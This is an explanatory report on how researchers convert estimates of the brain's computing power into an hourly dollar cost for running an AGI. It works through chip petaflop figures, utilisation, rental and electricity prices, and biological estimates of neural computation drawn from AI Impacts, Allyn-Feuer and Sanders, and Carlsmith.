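# The hourly cost of running an AGI: from petaflops to dollars

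## What the estimate measures and how petaflops become dollars per hour

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do. Its hourly running cost is the price of the computing power it would use in an hour. This does not include the cost of creating the system. Researchers usually estimate how many arithmetic operations per second a human-level system would need, most often based on how much computing the human brain does, and then multiply by the market price of computing power.

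Estimates of the hourly cost vary enormously. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware*, a calculation at 2015 prices by a group that researches the future of AI, puts hardware with the brain's arithmetic speed at $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. That spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain, because AI Impacts used a single hardware price, equal to about $70 for an hour of a quadrillion operations per second. When AI Impacts instead measured the brain by how fast it moves signals around, the range was $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and when it measured only storage, the cost was below ten cents an hour. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates $3 million to $30 million an hour on one kind of rented hardware.

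Forecasters want to know the hourly cost of running an AGI so that they can compare it with human wages. AI Impacts puts those at very roughly $100 an hour, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use $25. If an AGI cost less than a human worker, firms would run as many copies as they could find chips for. At $1 million an hour, an AGI would cost nearly $9 billion a year to run, so its owners would save it for problems worth the expense.

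The comparison can also be used to check the estimates. Grace (2015), in AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, used a low estimate of the brain's speed by the roboticist Hans Moravec and got a hardware cost of about $3 an hour. Grace reasoned that if this were right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". There was no robot revolution in 2015, so at least one of those premises was false. A higher estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil gave $1,000 an hour, a cost at which the hardware would begin to compete only with very highly paid people.

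The hourly cost matters more for some AI risks than for others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that it hardly matters if the worry is a single catastrophic act by a superintelligent system, since the system need act only once. But cost is nearly all that matters for the risk that AI takes over ordinary work in bulk.

### What counts as an AGI

Some definitions of AGI include a limit on cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as AI that could learn nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". An AI that cost a million dollars an hour to run would not meet that definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore call the contest's version "transformative AGI". They distinguish it from "expensive superhuman AGI", which would be capable enough but cost too much, and from "cheap but uneven AGI",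 which would meet the cost limit but fail at many tasks.

AI Impacts calls software human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce any behaviour a human can produce. That makes the brain's computing power the right answer by definition, and excludes a program that does the same work with a hundredth of the arithmetic. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asks the looser question of how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith adds that this software may be very hard to create, and that the most efficient way of doing a task need not resemble the brain's.

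Estimating the cost of an AGI requires a definition that specifies what it can do without assuming a price. "Able to do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do" is such a definition, though it leaves borderline cases unclear.

### Rates, totals and the difference between training and running

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer holds in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of floating-point operations per second. Many writers call this rate "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the plural of FLOP. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, so figures from different sources can differ by a factor of two without any real disagreement.

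In this report, "petaflop" always means a rate of 10^15 operations per second. One petaflop sustained for an hour is a petaflop-hour, or 3.6 × 10^18 operations, just as one kilowatt sustained for an hour is a kilowatt-hour. Petaflops measure a machine's computing capacity, and the customer pays for petaflop-hours.

Training needs totals. Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, by working through a huge body of examples. Researchers often state its size in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to do a piece of work. For language models, which read and write text in tokens of about three quarters of a word, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts about 6 operations per active parameter per token in training and about 2 in running. (Active parameters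 are the ones a model uses for a given token; many large models use only a fraction of what they store.)

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in its main training run. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 38,700 petaflop-days. It lasted 21.9 days, so it averaged about 1,770 petaflops. The finished model needs only about 47 billion operations to write one token. Carlsmith gives a similar contrast for an image classifier, whose training took about a billion times as many operations as classifying one picture.

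Confusing a rate with a total can throw an estimate off by many orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that an AGI needs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second to run and 10^30 to 10^35 operations in total to train. They get the lower training figure by multiplying 10^21 operations per second by thirty years of learning, which is about a billion seconds.

### Why one chip has several petaflop figures

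NVIDIA lists the H100, the data-centre AI chip it brought out in 2022–23, at 0.034 petaflops for one kind of arithmetic and nearly 4 for another. Most of the difference comes from precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, but AI models can work with far fewer, which lets the chip calculate faster.

The rest comes from sparsity. If half of a model's parameters are zero in a fixed pattern, the chip can skip multiplying by them, and manufacturers advertise the resulting speed, which is up to twice as high. Yuan and Long (2026) say in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that deployed language models do not use this mode. The speed without skipping, called the dense speed, is the one that matters for most purposes. NVIDIA labels its figures for Rubin, a newer chip, as sparse or dense.

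| Petaflops per chip | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit, dense | 0.99 | 4 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1.98 | not listed |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 | 17.5 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.96 | not listed |
| 4-bit, dense | not listed | 35 |
| 4-bit, sparse | not listed | 50 |

At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, an H100 costs $2.53 per petaflop-hour of dense 16-bit speed, or 63 cents per petaflop-hour of sparse 8-bit speed. The petaflops an AGI needs and the petaflops being priced therefore have to be measured at the same precision and sparsity. Estimates based on the brain usually don't specify a bit width, so whoever prices them has to choose one.

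### Peak speed and useful speed

All the speeds in the table are theoretical peaks. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates the H100's 16-bit figure as 132 processing blocks times 4,096 operations per block per clock cycle times 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives 989 trillion operations per second. A chip would reach that peak only if every block did useful arithmetic on every cycle. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves.

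In training, the share is often a quarter or less. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, found an average of about 20% over two weeks on a set of the company's own clusters, where engineers regard 35–50% as healthy. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, the mean was 25%. Even these percentages can mislead. Software reported 54% for one job because it counted operations that the model never performed, and the corrected figure was 18%. On another run, engineers switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit alone. Useful speed stayed roughly the same, but utilisation rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) avoids this problem by stating the utilisation of its 4-bit runs against the 16-bit peak, so that the percentage tracks the work done.

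Some rented time also produces nothing useful. Reflection AI reports 21% utilisation for Beam's main training run in steady operation, and 18% including the slow warm-up after restarts. But only 77% of the 21.9 days went into progress that the company kept; crashes, recoveries and other uses of the cluster took the rest. Over the whole period, the chips delivered roughly 13 or 14% of their peak. A cost calculation should use that figure, because anyone renting by the hour pays for the whole period.

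Running a model is a different problem, and it is the one that matters for an AGI's hourly cost. A language model reads a prompt all at once but writes its answer one token at a time. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) measured a version of the H100 doing both in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*. Its arithmetic units were about 92% busy on the main matrix multiplications while reading and about 9% busy while writing, with at most eight requests at a time. Measuring how busy the units were overstates the useful work done while writing, because the chip multiplies in blocks of 64 rows and most of those rows were empty.

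The cause is the time it takes to fetch data from memory. To write a token, the chip must fetch the model's active parameters. At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes and needs about two operations, or about one operation per byte. The chip that Siavashi and colleagues tested can do about 214 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so a single user could use roughly half a percent of its peak speed. Operators raise this share by serving many users together, because each fetch of the parameters then serves all of them. The gain is limited because, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each user's conversation has its own stored working data, which the chip must fetch separately.

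Yuan and Long calculate how much difference scale can make to utilization. The open model DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, generated 620 tokens per second in total on a machine with eight H100s, using 0.6% of the machine's peak compute. They estimate 20–25% for clusters of about a hundred chips or more with thousands of users. Their paper promotes a rival chip, so they have a reason to emphasize the low figure, but the arithmetic behind it is correct and easy to check.

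### The cost formula

With these pieces the conversion is short:

**hourly cost = (useful petaflops needed ÷ utilisation) × price per petaflop-hour of peak speed**

Dividing the useful speed by utilisation gives the peak speed one has to rent. A price per *useful* petaflop-hour already accounts for utilisation, so the division is unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume an H100 delivers about 4 petaflops at best and about 1 in practice, and rents for $2.50 an hour. That is 62.5 cents per peak petaflop-hour or, at 25% utilisation, $2.50 per useful petaflop-hour. Dividing the $2.50 by 25% would count utilisation twice and give an incorrect price of $10.

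At $2.50 per useful petaflop-hour:

- 1 petaflop costs $2.50 an hour;
- 10 petaflops cost $25 an hour, the wage that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use as their threshold;
- $1 million an hour buys 400,000 petaflops, or 4 × 10^20 operations per second.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that assuming one useful petaflop from an H100 is generous. That is the chip's entire dense peak at 16 bits, or half its dense peak at 8 bits. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, a good result in training, the same rent comes to about $6.30 per useful petaflop-hour.

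The formula also counts only arithmetic. Carlsmith's estimates assume, as an idealisation, that memory and the connections between chips are adequate to keep the arithmetic going. A machine with enough petaflops but too little memory could not run the system at all.

### Clock hours and human-equivalent hours

The formula gives the cost of running the machine for one hour of clock time. A wage pays for an hour of human work, so a comparison between the two has to use the human-equivalent hour, which is the AI work that replaces one hour of a person's work, however long the machine takes.

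In estimates based on the brain, a clock hour and a human-equivalent hour are usually the same. A machine that matched the brain's computing second by second would presumably work at the brain's pace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore price an AGI running "in real time" and compare the result with $25 an hour "per human equivalent". Real AI systems don't work at that pace. A system that uses 10 useful petaflops, and so costs $25 per clock hour, costs $2.50 per human-equivalent hour if it does an hour of a person's work in six minutes. If it needs four hours, counting failed attempts, the human-equivalent hour costs $100.

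A machine may also do several people's work at once. Yuan and Long estimate that an eight-H100 machine costs $21 an hour to own and power and can serve about sixteen users of DeepSeek-R1 at a comfortable speed, or about $1.30 per user per clock hour. The cost per human-equivalent hour depends on how much of a person's work the model does in that time.

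## The published estimates of the hourly cost

Two published calculations convert computing power into dollars per hour, one by AI Impacts at 2015 prices and one by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in 2023. AI Impacts priced the full range of existing estimates of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that the low estimates were wrong, and priced a tenfold range near the top of what they understood Carlsmith to allow.

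### Pricing the brain's arithmetic

AI Impacts put the price of hardware in 2015 at about $3 for every billion operations per second. Spread over five years of continuous use, or 43,800 hours, that comes to about $7 × 10^-14 an hour for each operation per second. The rest is one multiplication at each end of the range:

- 10^13.5 operations per second × $7 × 10^-14 = about $2 an hour;
- 10^25 operations per second × $7 × 10^-14 = $700 billion an hour.

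Buying the machine would cost between about $100,000 and $30 quadrillion. The upper figure is roughly 400 times the world's economic output in 2015. The hourly figures cover the purchase price but not electricity, and they assume that the machine runs constantly. If it ran only 40 hours a week, each hour would cost about four times as much.

The $3-an-hour calculation by Grace (2015) helps explain why the two ends are so far apart. Moravec had estimated that 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed) would be enough to match a brain. Grace converted this with a rule of thumb based on real computers, in which millions of floating-point operations per second equal 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. The result is 3 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second, the low end of AI Impacts' range.

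The high end matches a figure from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 estimated what it would take to emulate a human brain on a computer at different levels of detail. Grace priced the three levels that participants in their workshop had found most plausible:

- a network of spiking neurons, which reproduces the pulses that neurons send one another, needs 10^18 operations per second, or about $100,000 an hour;
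- a simulation of the neurons' electrical behaviour needs 10^22, or about $1 billion an hour;
- a simulation that also follows the brain's chemistry needs 10^25, or about $1 trillion an hour.

(Grace's last figure is higher than AI Impacts' $700 billion only because Grace rounded the hardware price up to $10^-13.)

The $700 billion is therefore the cost of simulating a brain down to its metabolism. It would be a reasonable figure for someone who wanted a faithful copy of a particular brain. It is a poor guide to the cost of a machine that only has to do a person's work, unless the work turns out to depend on the brain's chemistry.

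Grace also calculated when each of the three kinds of emulation would cost as much as a $100-an-hour human. If hardware prices kept falling by a factor of ten about every four years, as they had been, this would happen in about 2027, 2043 and 2055.

### Pricing the brain's communication

Since moving data can limit a computer more than arithmetic does, AI Impacts made a second estimate using traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The measure comes from a test in which a computer searches a very large network of points joined by lines, called edges. Following an edge takes almost no arithmetic but usually requires fetching data from elsewhere in the machine, so a high TEPS score shows that the machine moves data quickly.

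The brain can be described in the same terms, with neurons as the points and synapses (the connections between neurons) as the edges. A signal that crosses a synapse traverses one edge, so a brain with 200 trillion synapses that each carried one signal a second would score 200 trillion TEPS. AI Impacts estimates that the human brain scores between 18 trillion and 640 trillion TEPS.

Hardware cost about $11,000 per billion TEPS in 2015, or 26 cents an hour when spread over five years with energy included. At that rate, 18,000 billion TEPS costs about $4,700 an hour and 640,000 billion costs about $170,000. The top of this range is only 36 times the bottom, whereas the top of the arithmetic range is about 350 billion times the bottom, probably because counting signals is much easier than deciding how much arithmetic each signal represents. Most of the disagreement about the brain's arithmetic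 concerns what happens inside neurons and synapses, which TEPS doesn't measure.

If a system needs both arithmetic and communication, the more demanding requirement sets the price. Adding the two costs would be a mistake, because a customer who buys a machine for its TEPS gets its arithmetic as well. On the low estimates, arithmetic alone would cost $2 an hour and communication alone would cost $4,700, so a machine that met both requirements would cost at least $4,700 an hour. At AI Impacts' arithmetic price, that would buy about 67 petaflops, some 2,000 times what the low estimate requires. On the high estimates, arithmetic sets the price, at $700 billion an hour compared with $170,000 for communication.

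Taken at face value, the TEPS estimate raises the low end of AI Impacts' range from $2 to $4,700 an hour. The higher figure applies only if a human-level system must move as many signals as a brain does, and a system with a different design might not need to. AI Impacts also warns that its list of costs is incomplete and may omit substantial ones.

### How the requirement rose from one petaflop to a million

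Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, which used the brain to forecast how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. In their account, Cotra assumed that the brain has about 10^15 synapses, that each carries a signal about once a second, and that each signal is worth one floating-point operation, which makes 10^15 operations per second, or one petaflop. For several calculations Cotra used 10^16 instead, which leaves a tenfold margin.

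Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then make two upward adjustments.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. In an artificial neural network, a synapse is a single number, and a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Biological synapses contain hundreds of proteins and come in many varieties, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that this machinery would not have evolved just to store one number. Their main evidence for the size of the adjustment is an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of one neuron from the cortex.

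Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply Cotra's estimate by about 100 because her method counts computation only when a neuron fires. A neuron that stays silent has also combined its inputs, and the silence is the result. They compare Cotra's method to estimating the size of a computer file by counting only the 1s in it. Since a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, they count 100 computations a second instead of one.

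The two adjustments together multiply the requirement by 100,000. The table shows how each changes the hourly cost on the two machines that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider.

| | Operations per second | Cost per hour, CS-2 | Cost per hour, H100 at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 10^15 to 10^16 | $36.50 to $365 | $2.50 to $25 |
| × 1,000 for complexity | 10^18 to 10^19 | $36,500 to $365,000 | $2,500 to $25,000 |
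| × 100 for timing | 10^20 to 10^21 | $3.65 million to $36.5 million | $250,000 to $2.5 million |

Without the two adjustments, an AGI running on H100s would already cost no more than the $25 wage threshold. The adjustments multiply that cost by at least 10,000. Researchers dispute both, and they affect the estimate more than anything about chips does.

The final range is also narrower than the argument justifies. Its tenfold width comes entirely from the margin Cotra added at the start. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give no range for either adjustment, although the factor of 1,000 rests mainly on one experiment with one kind of neuron and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

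### The same requirement on two machines

The $3 million to $30 million figure is based on the CS-2, a computer that Cerebras built around a single chip the size of a dinner plate. Most manufacturers cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras uses nearly the whole wafer as one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had been discussing a Cerebras white paper on training brain-sized models, and they used the same machine to calculate the running cost. They give its speed as 5 petaflops at 16 bits and its lease price as about $1.6 million a year.

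A year has 8,760 hours, so the lease costs about $183 an hour, or $36.50 per petaflop-hour. At that price, 100,000 petaflops cost $3.65 million an hour and 1,000,000 petaflops cost $36.5 million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead calculate that a CS-2 performs about 10^17 operations per dollar, divide the operations needed in an hour by that number, and round the results down to $3 million and $30 million. The rounding lowers the figures by almost a fifth, which hardly matters in an estimate this uncertain.

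An AGI at the low end would need 20,000 wafer-scale CS-2s, which would cost $32 billion a year to lease. At the high end it would need 200,000, at $320 billion a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that nobody could place such an order without disrupting the market, but they set the problem aside.

Immediately afterwards they repeat the calculation with the H100 and get a much lower answer. In May 2023 the lowest price they found for renting one was $4.76 an hour, from the cloud company CoreWeave. They estimated that the chip and its electricity cost at least $1 an hour over five years, so no supplier could go below that for long. For an AGI they assumed $2.50, on the grounds that a customer of that size would get a better price than CoreWeave's. Counting each H100 as one useful petaflop, the system needs 100,000 to 1,000,000 chips:

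- at the $4.76 that CoreWeave charged, it costs $476,000 to $4.76 million an hour;
- at the assumed $2.50, it costs $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour;
- at the $1 floor, it costs $100,000 to $1 million an hour.

The CS-2 result is about 15 times the H100 result at $2.50. Both calculations assume the same number of petaflops and, in effect, that the machine always runs at its full 16-bit speed, so the whole difference comes from price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly assume 100% utilisation for the CS-2, and their figure of one useful petaflop per H100 implies the same. At 40% utilisation, either result would be two and a half times as high.

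The CS-2 was an expensive source of computing power. It cost $36.50 per petaflop-hour, about half of what AI Impacts had estimated for ordinary hardware in 2015. If prices had kept falling tenfold every four years, a petaflop-hour would have cost about 70 cents by 2023. The comparison ignores other differences between chips, but it shows that the 2023 market allowed lower costs than the $3 million to $30 million range.

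Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem to have thought so too, because they use the H100 price in the rest of their analysis. They summarise their result by saying that a human-level AGI "might cost about $1 million per hour to run", which is inside the H100 range and well below the CS-2 range. Their best estimate at 2023 prices is therefore $250,000 to $2.5 million per hour, or about $1 million as a single figure.

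### Electricity and the other costs in a wage

Rent includes electricity, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also calculate the cost of electricity separately, because they think its price will be harder to reduce than the price of chips. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load. They double this for the other electronics in the machine, double it again for cooling, and halve it because the chip will not always run at full load. The resulting 1.4 kilowatts costs about 10 cents an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

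Electricity for one H100 costs about $0.10 an hour, only 4% of the $2.50 rent. But an AGI that needed a million H100s would use $100,000 of electricity an hour, and one that needed 100,000 would use $10,000. Even if the chips were free, the electricity would cost hundreds or thousands of times a human wage. For a system with the brain's computing power (as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate it) to compete with people, engineers would have to make chips vastly more energy-efficient, not just cheaper.

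Their $25 threshold has to cover the computing needed to run the system, its share of the cost of training and, for physical work, a robot body. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest a split of about $8 for each. Running costs would then have to fall from about $1 million an hour to about $8, a factor of 125,000, which they describe as roughly five orders of magnitude. Leaving out the robot body for an AGI that did only desk work would change this factor very little.

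### From a brain to an AGI

So far the calculation gives the price of a brain's worth of computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from the brain because it is the only existing system that can do everything an AGI is supposed to do. They do not claim that an AGI will need exactly as much computing as a brain, or that it will work by emulating one. They compare AGI and brains to aeroplanes and birds, which both fly but have quite different requirements.

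They give reasons why an AGI might need much less. A conventional program can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors, whereas a person doing the same sum uses an enormous number of neurons. An AI system can also switch off what it isn't using. A person answering telephones keeps a visual system, a sense of smell and athletic reflexes running throughout the shift, but an AI built for the same job would not need them. Language models also work with words, which people have already condensed from raw experience, so the models can skip much of the processing that a brain does on sights and sounds.

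The first AGI might instead need more computing than a brain, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, mainly because early designs tend to be wasteful. Evolution has had a very long time to make brains efficient, and engineers still have trouble matching muscles or photosynthesis.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leave this open. They divide the computing an AGI might need into ten bands, from 10^16 operations per second or less up to 10^25 or more, and give each band a 10% chance. At $2.50 per petaflop-hour, the lowest band corresponds to $25 an hour or less and the highest to $25 billion an hour or more. Their uncertainty about AGI, as opposed to the brain, is therefore almost as wide as AI Impacts', and $1 million an hour is near the middle of the range. That figure is what an AGI would cost on 2023 hardware if it needed as much computing as they think a brain does.

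This also explains how they can believe both that a brain's worth of computing costs $1 million an hour and that an AGI might one day cost less than a person. They expect hardware to become 10 to 100 times cheaper per operation by 2043. The remaining factor of 1,000 to 10,000 would have to come from systems that need less computing than a brain. They are more than 99% sure that if AGI reaches human cost by 2043, this lower need for computing will be the main reason, but they see only a 16% chance that running costs will fall that far.

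Sanders, who works at OpenAI, has kept to this position in later replies to readers. Sanders thinks AGI by 2043 is far more likely than *transformative* AGI by 2043, which must be as cheap as human labour. The paper gives transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043. Sanders roughly guessed 3% by 2053, partly because ten more years would give researchers time to make their algorithms more efficient.

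In another exchange, a reader proposed that a transformative AGI might run on 32 A100s, the NVIDIA chips that preceded the H100. At 87 cents an hour each, the 32 chips would cost $27.84 an hour. Sanders answered that nobody knows whether 32 would be enough and that the paper explains why it would probably take more. Sanders added that the brain was only a starting point for the estimate, to which the two authors had applied "a giant confidence interval".

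The reader's estimate and the paper's use similar prices for computing. An A100 has a dense 16-bit speed of about 0.31 petaflops, so 32 of them provide about 10 petaflops, at $2.79 per petaflop-hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume $2.50. The reader's AGI is cheaper because it needs 10 petaflops, while they estimate that a brain needs at least 100,000.

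## Estimates of the brain's computing power from biology and physics

Because a brain does not perform floating-point operations, researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work. They start from something they can measure, such as the number of synapses in the brain or its energy use, and convert it into operations per second. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's biology the computer has to reproduce.

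### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, whose figure became the low end of AI Impacts' range, started his estimate from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists know roughly what the retina does and can measure the light that enters it and the signals that leave it. About a million nerve fibres carry those signals to the brain.

Moravec took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. Images that follow one another faster than about ten a second blur together, so he allowed ten detections a second for each fibre:

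1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

According to Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and estimated that the whole brain performs 10^14 calculations per second, or 100 million MIPS. Grace converted this estimate into 3 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second.

The scaling from the retina to the whole brain is uncertain. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, which would lower the result to about 4 × 10^12. Anders Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which gives 10^12 to 10^13, but Moravec objected that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15.

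The estimate of 10^9 for the retina itself is also probably too low. Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it adapts to different light levels and responds when a flash is missing from a regular series.

### Choosing a level of detail

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to work out how much computation it would take to simulate its parts. Grace priced three levels of detail from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, but the full list includes much finer levels.

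| What the simulation follows | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| The pulses of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Electrical behaviour inside each neuron | 10^22 |
| The brain's metabolism | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Each figure is the number of parts multiplied by the operations per part and the number of time steps per second. Carlsmith considers the figures very rough and noticed that one doesn't fit the method. A simulation of pulses with 10^15 parts, 10 operations per part and 1,000 steps per second needs 10^19 operations per second, ten times the roadmap's figure.

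The workshop participants who favoured the levels from pulses to metabolism were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Even within that range, the highest estimate of the brain's computing power is ten million times the lowest.

A simulation can also need far more arithmetic than the thing it simulates performs. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a 2017 NVIDIA chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second. It actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neuroscientists might be making the same mistake when they count synapses, and they don't yet understand the brain well enough to tell.

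### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report and used four methods to estimate the brain's computing power. He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. It leaves out processes inside a cell that don't affect those signals.

A neuron signals by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre. The fibre branches and ends at synapses on other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too.

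The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each spike:

- at the low end, 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 operation = 10^13 operations per second;
- at the high end, 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 operations = 10^17 operations per second.

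Some earlier estimates used 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith chose a much lower rate mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons.

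The single operation at the low end adds the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this. If so, the brain's requirement could be priced using a chip's faster 8-bit speed. Sarpeshkar's estimate allowed 40 operations for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. The 100 operations at the high end cover that estimate and leave room for other complications.

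The computer also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith counts time steps instead of spikes for this. The amount of computation needed depends on how detailed the neuron model is.

| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron | Total for 10^11 neurons, per second |
|---|---|---|
| The simple function used in artificial neural networks | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13 every millisecond | 10^15 |
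| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, so he uses 10^17 as his high estimate here too. The experiment behind Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' adjustment for complexity would imply about 10^21.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Simple learning rules need perhaps 3 to 5 operations each time a synapse changes. The standard method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the work of running one. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning, which keeps it within the same range, but he calls learning one of his largest uncertainties.

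He expects the brain's other signals to add little. Many of the chemical ones travel slowly and affect whole groups of cells at once. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

The mechanistic method therefore gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, or 0.01 to 100 petaflops. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one. One argument for a lower figure is that neurons seem to duplicate one another's work. About ten variables may be enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, so a computer might not have to simulate every cell.

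### Scaling up from artificial vision

Carlsmith's functional method generalizes Moravec's. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing power needed for that job to the whole brain.

Neural networks now model the retina more completely than Moravec's edge detectors. Two research teams trained networks to predict the spikes of the retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates that the network trained on salamander retinas needs about 10^7 operations per second for each cell, and the one trained on primate retinas about 10^8. For a million cells, that comes to 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20.

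These are the highest figures that the functional method produces, and Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low. The salamander figure is based on the assumption that 2,500 cells share one network. If only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment shared it, the computation per cell would be about 200 times higher. The networks may also use far more arithmetic than the task requires, since nobody has shown that their designs are necessary.

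Estimates based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, are lower. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer report, Carlsmith (2020) compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10^9 operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need about 10^10 operations per second to match their speed. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If it did nothing but classify pictures, and did so no better than EfficientNet-B2, scaling up by neuron count would give only 10^11 to 10^12 operations per second for the whole brain.

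But the visual cortex also helps to guide movement and to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, and people cope much better than the network with distorted or unusual images. If classifying pictures is 1% of the visual cortex's work, and doing it as well as a person takes 100 times as much arithmetic as the network uses, the estimate for the brain rises to between 10^15 and 10^16. Nobody knows either number, so this method can't narrow the range much. Carlsmith takes it as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low.

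### The limit set by energy

Erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasure reduces a bit's disorder, because a bit that could be either 0 or 1 is left with only one possible state. The second law of thermodynamics requires the disorder of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, which happens when they absorb heat. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, the minimum heat per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature.

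At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) = about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

(Sandberg's published limit of 1.6 × 10^22 is higher because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is less than the formula gives.)

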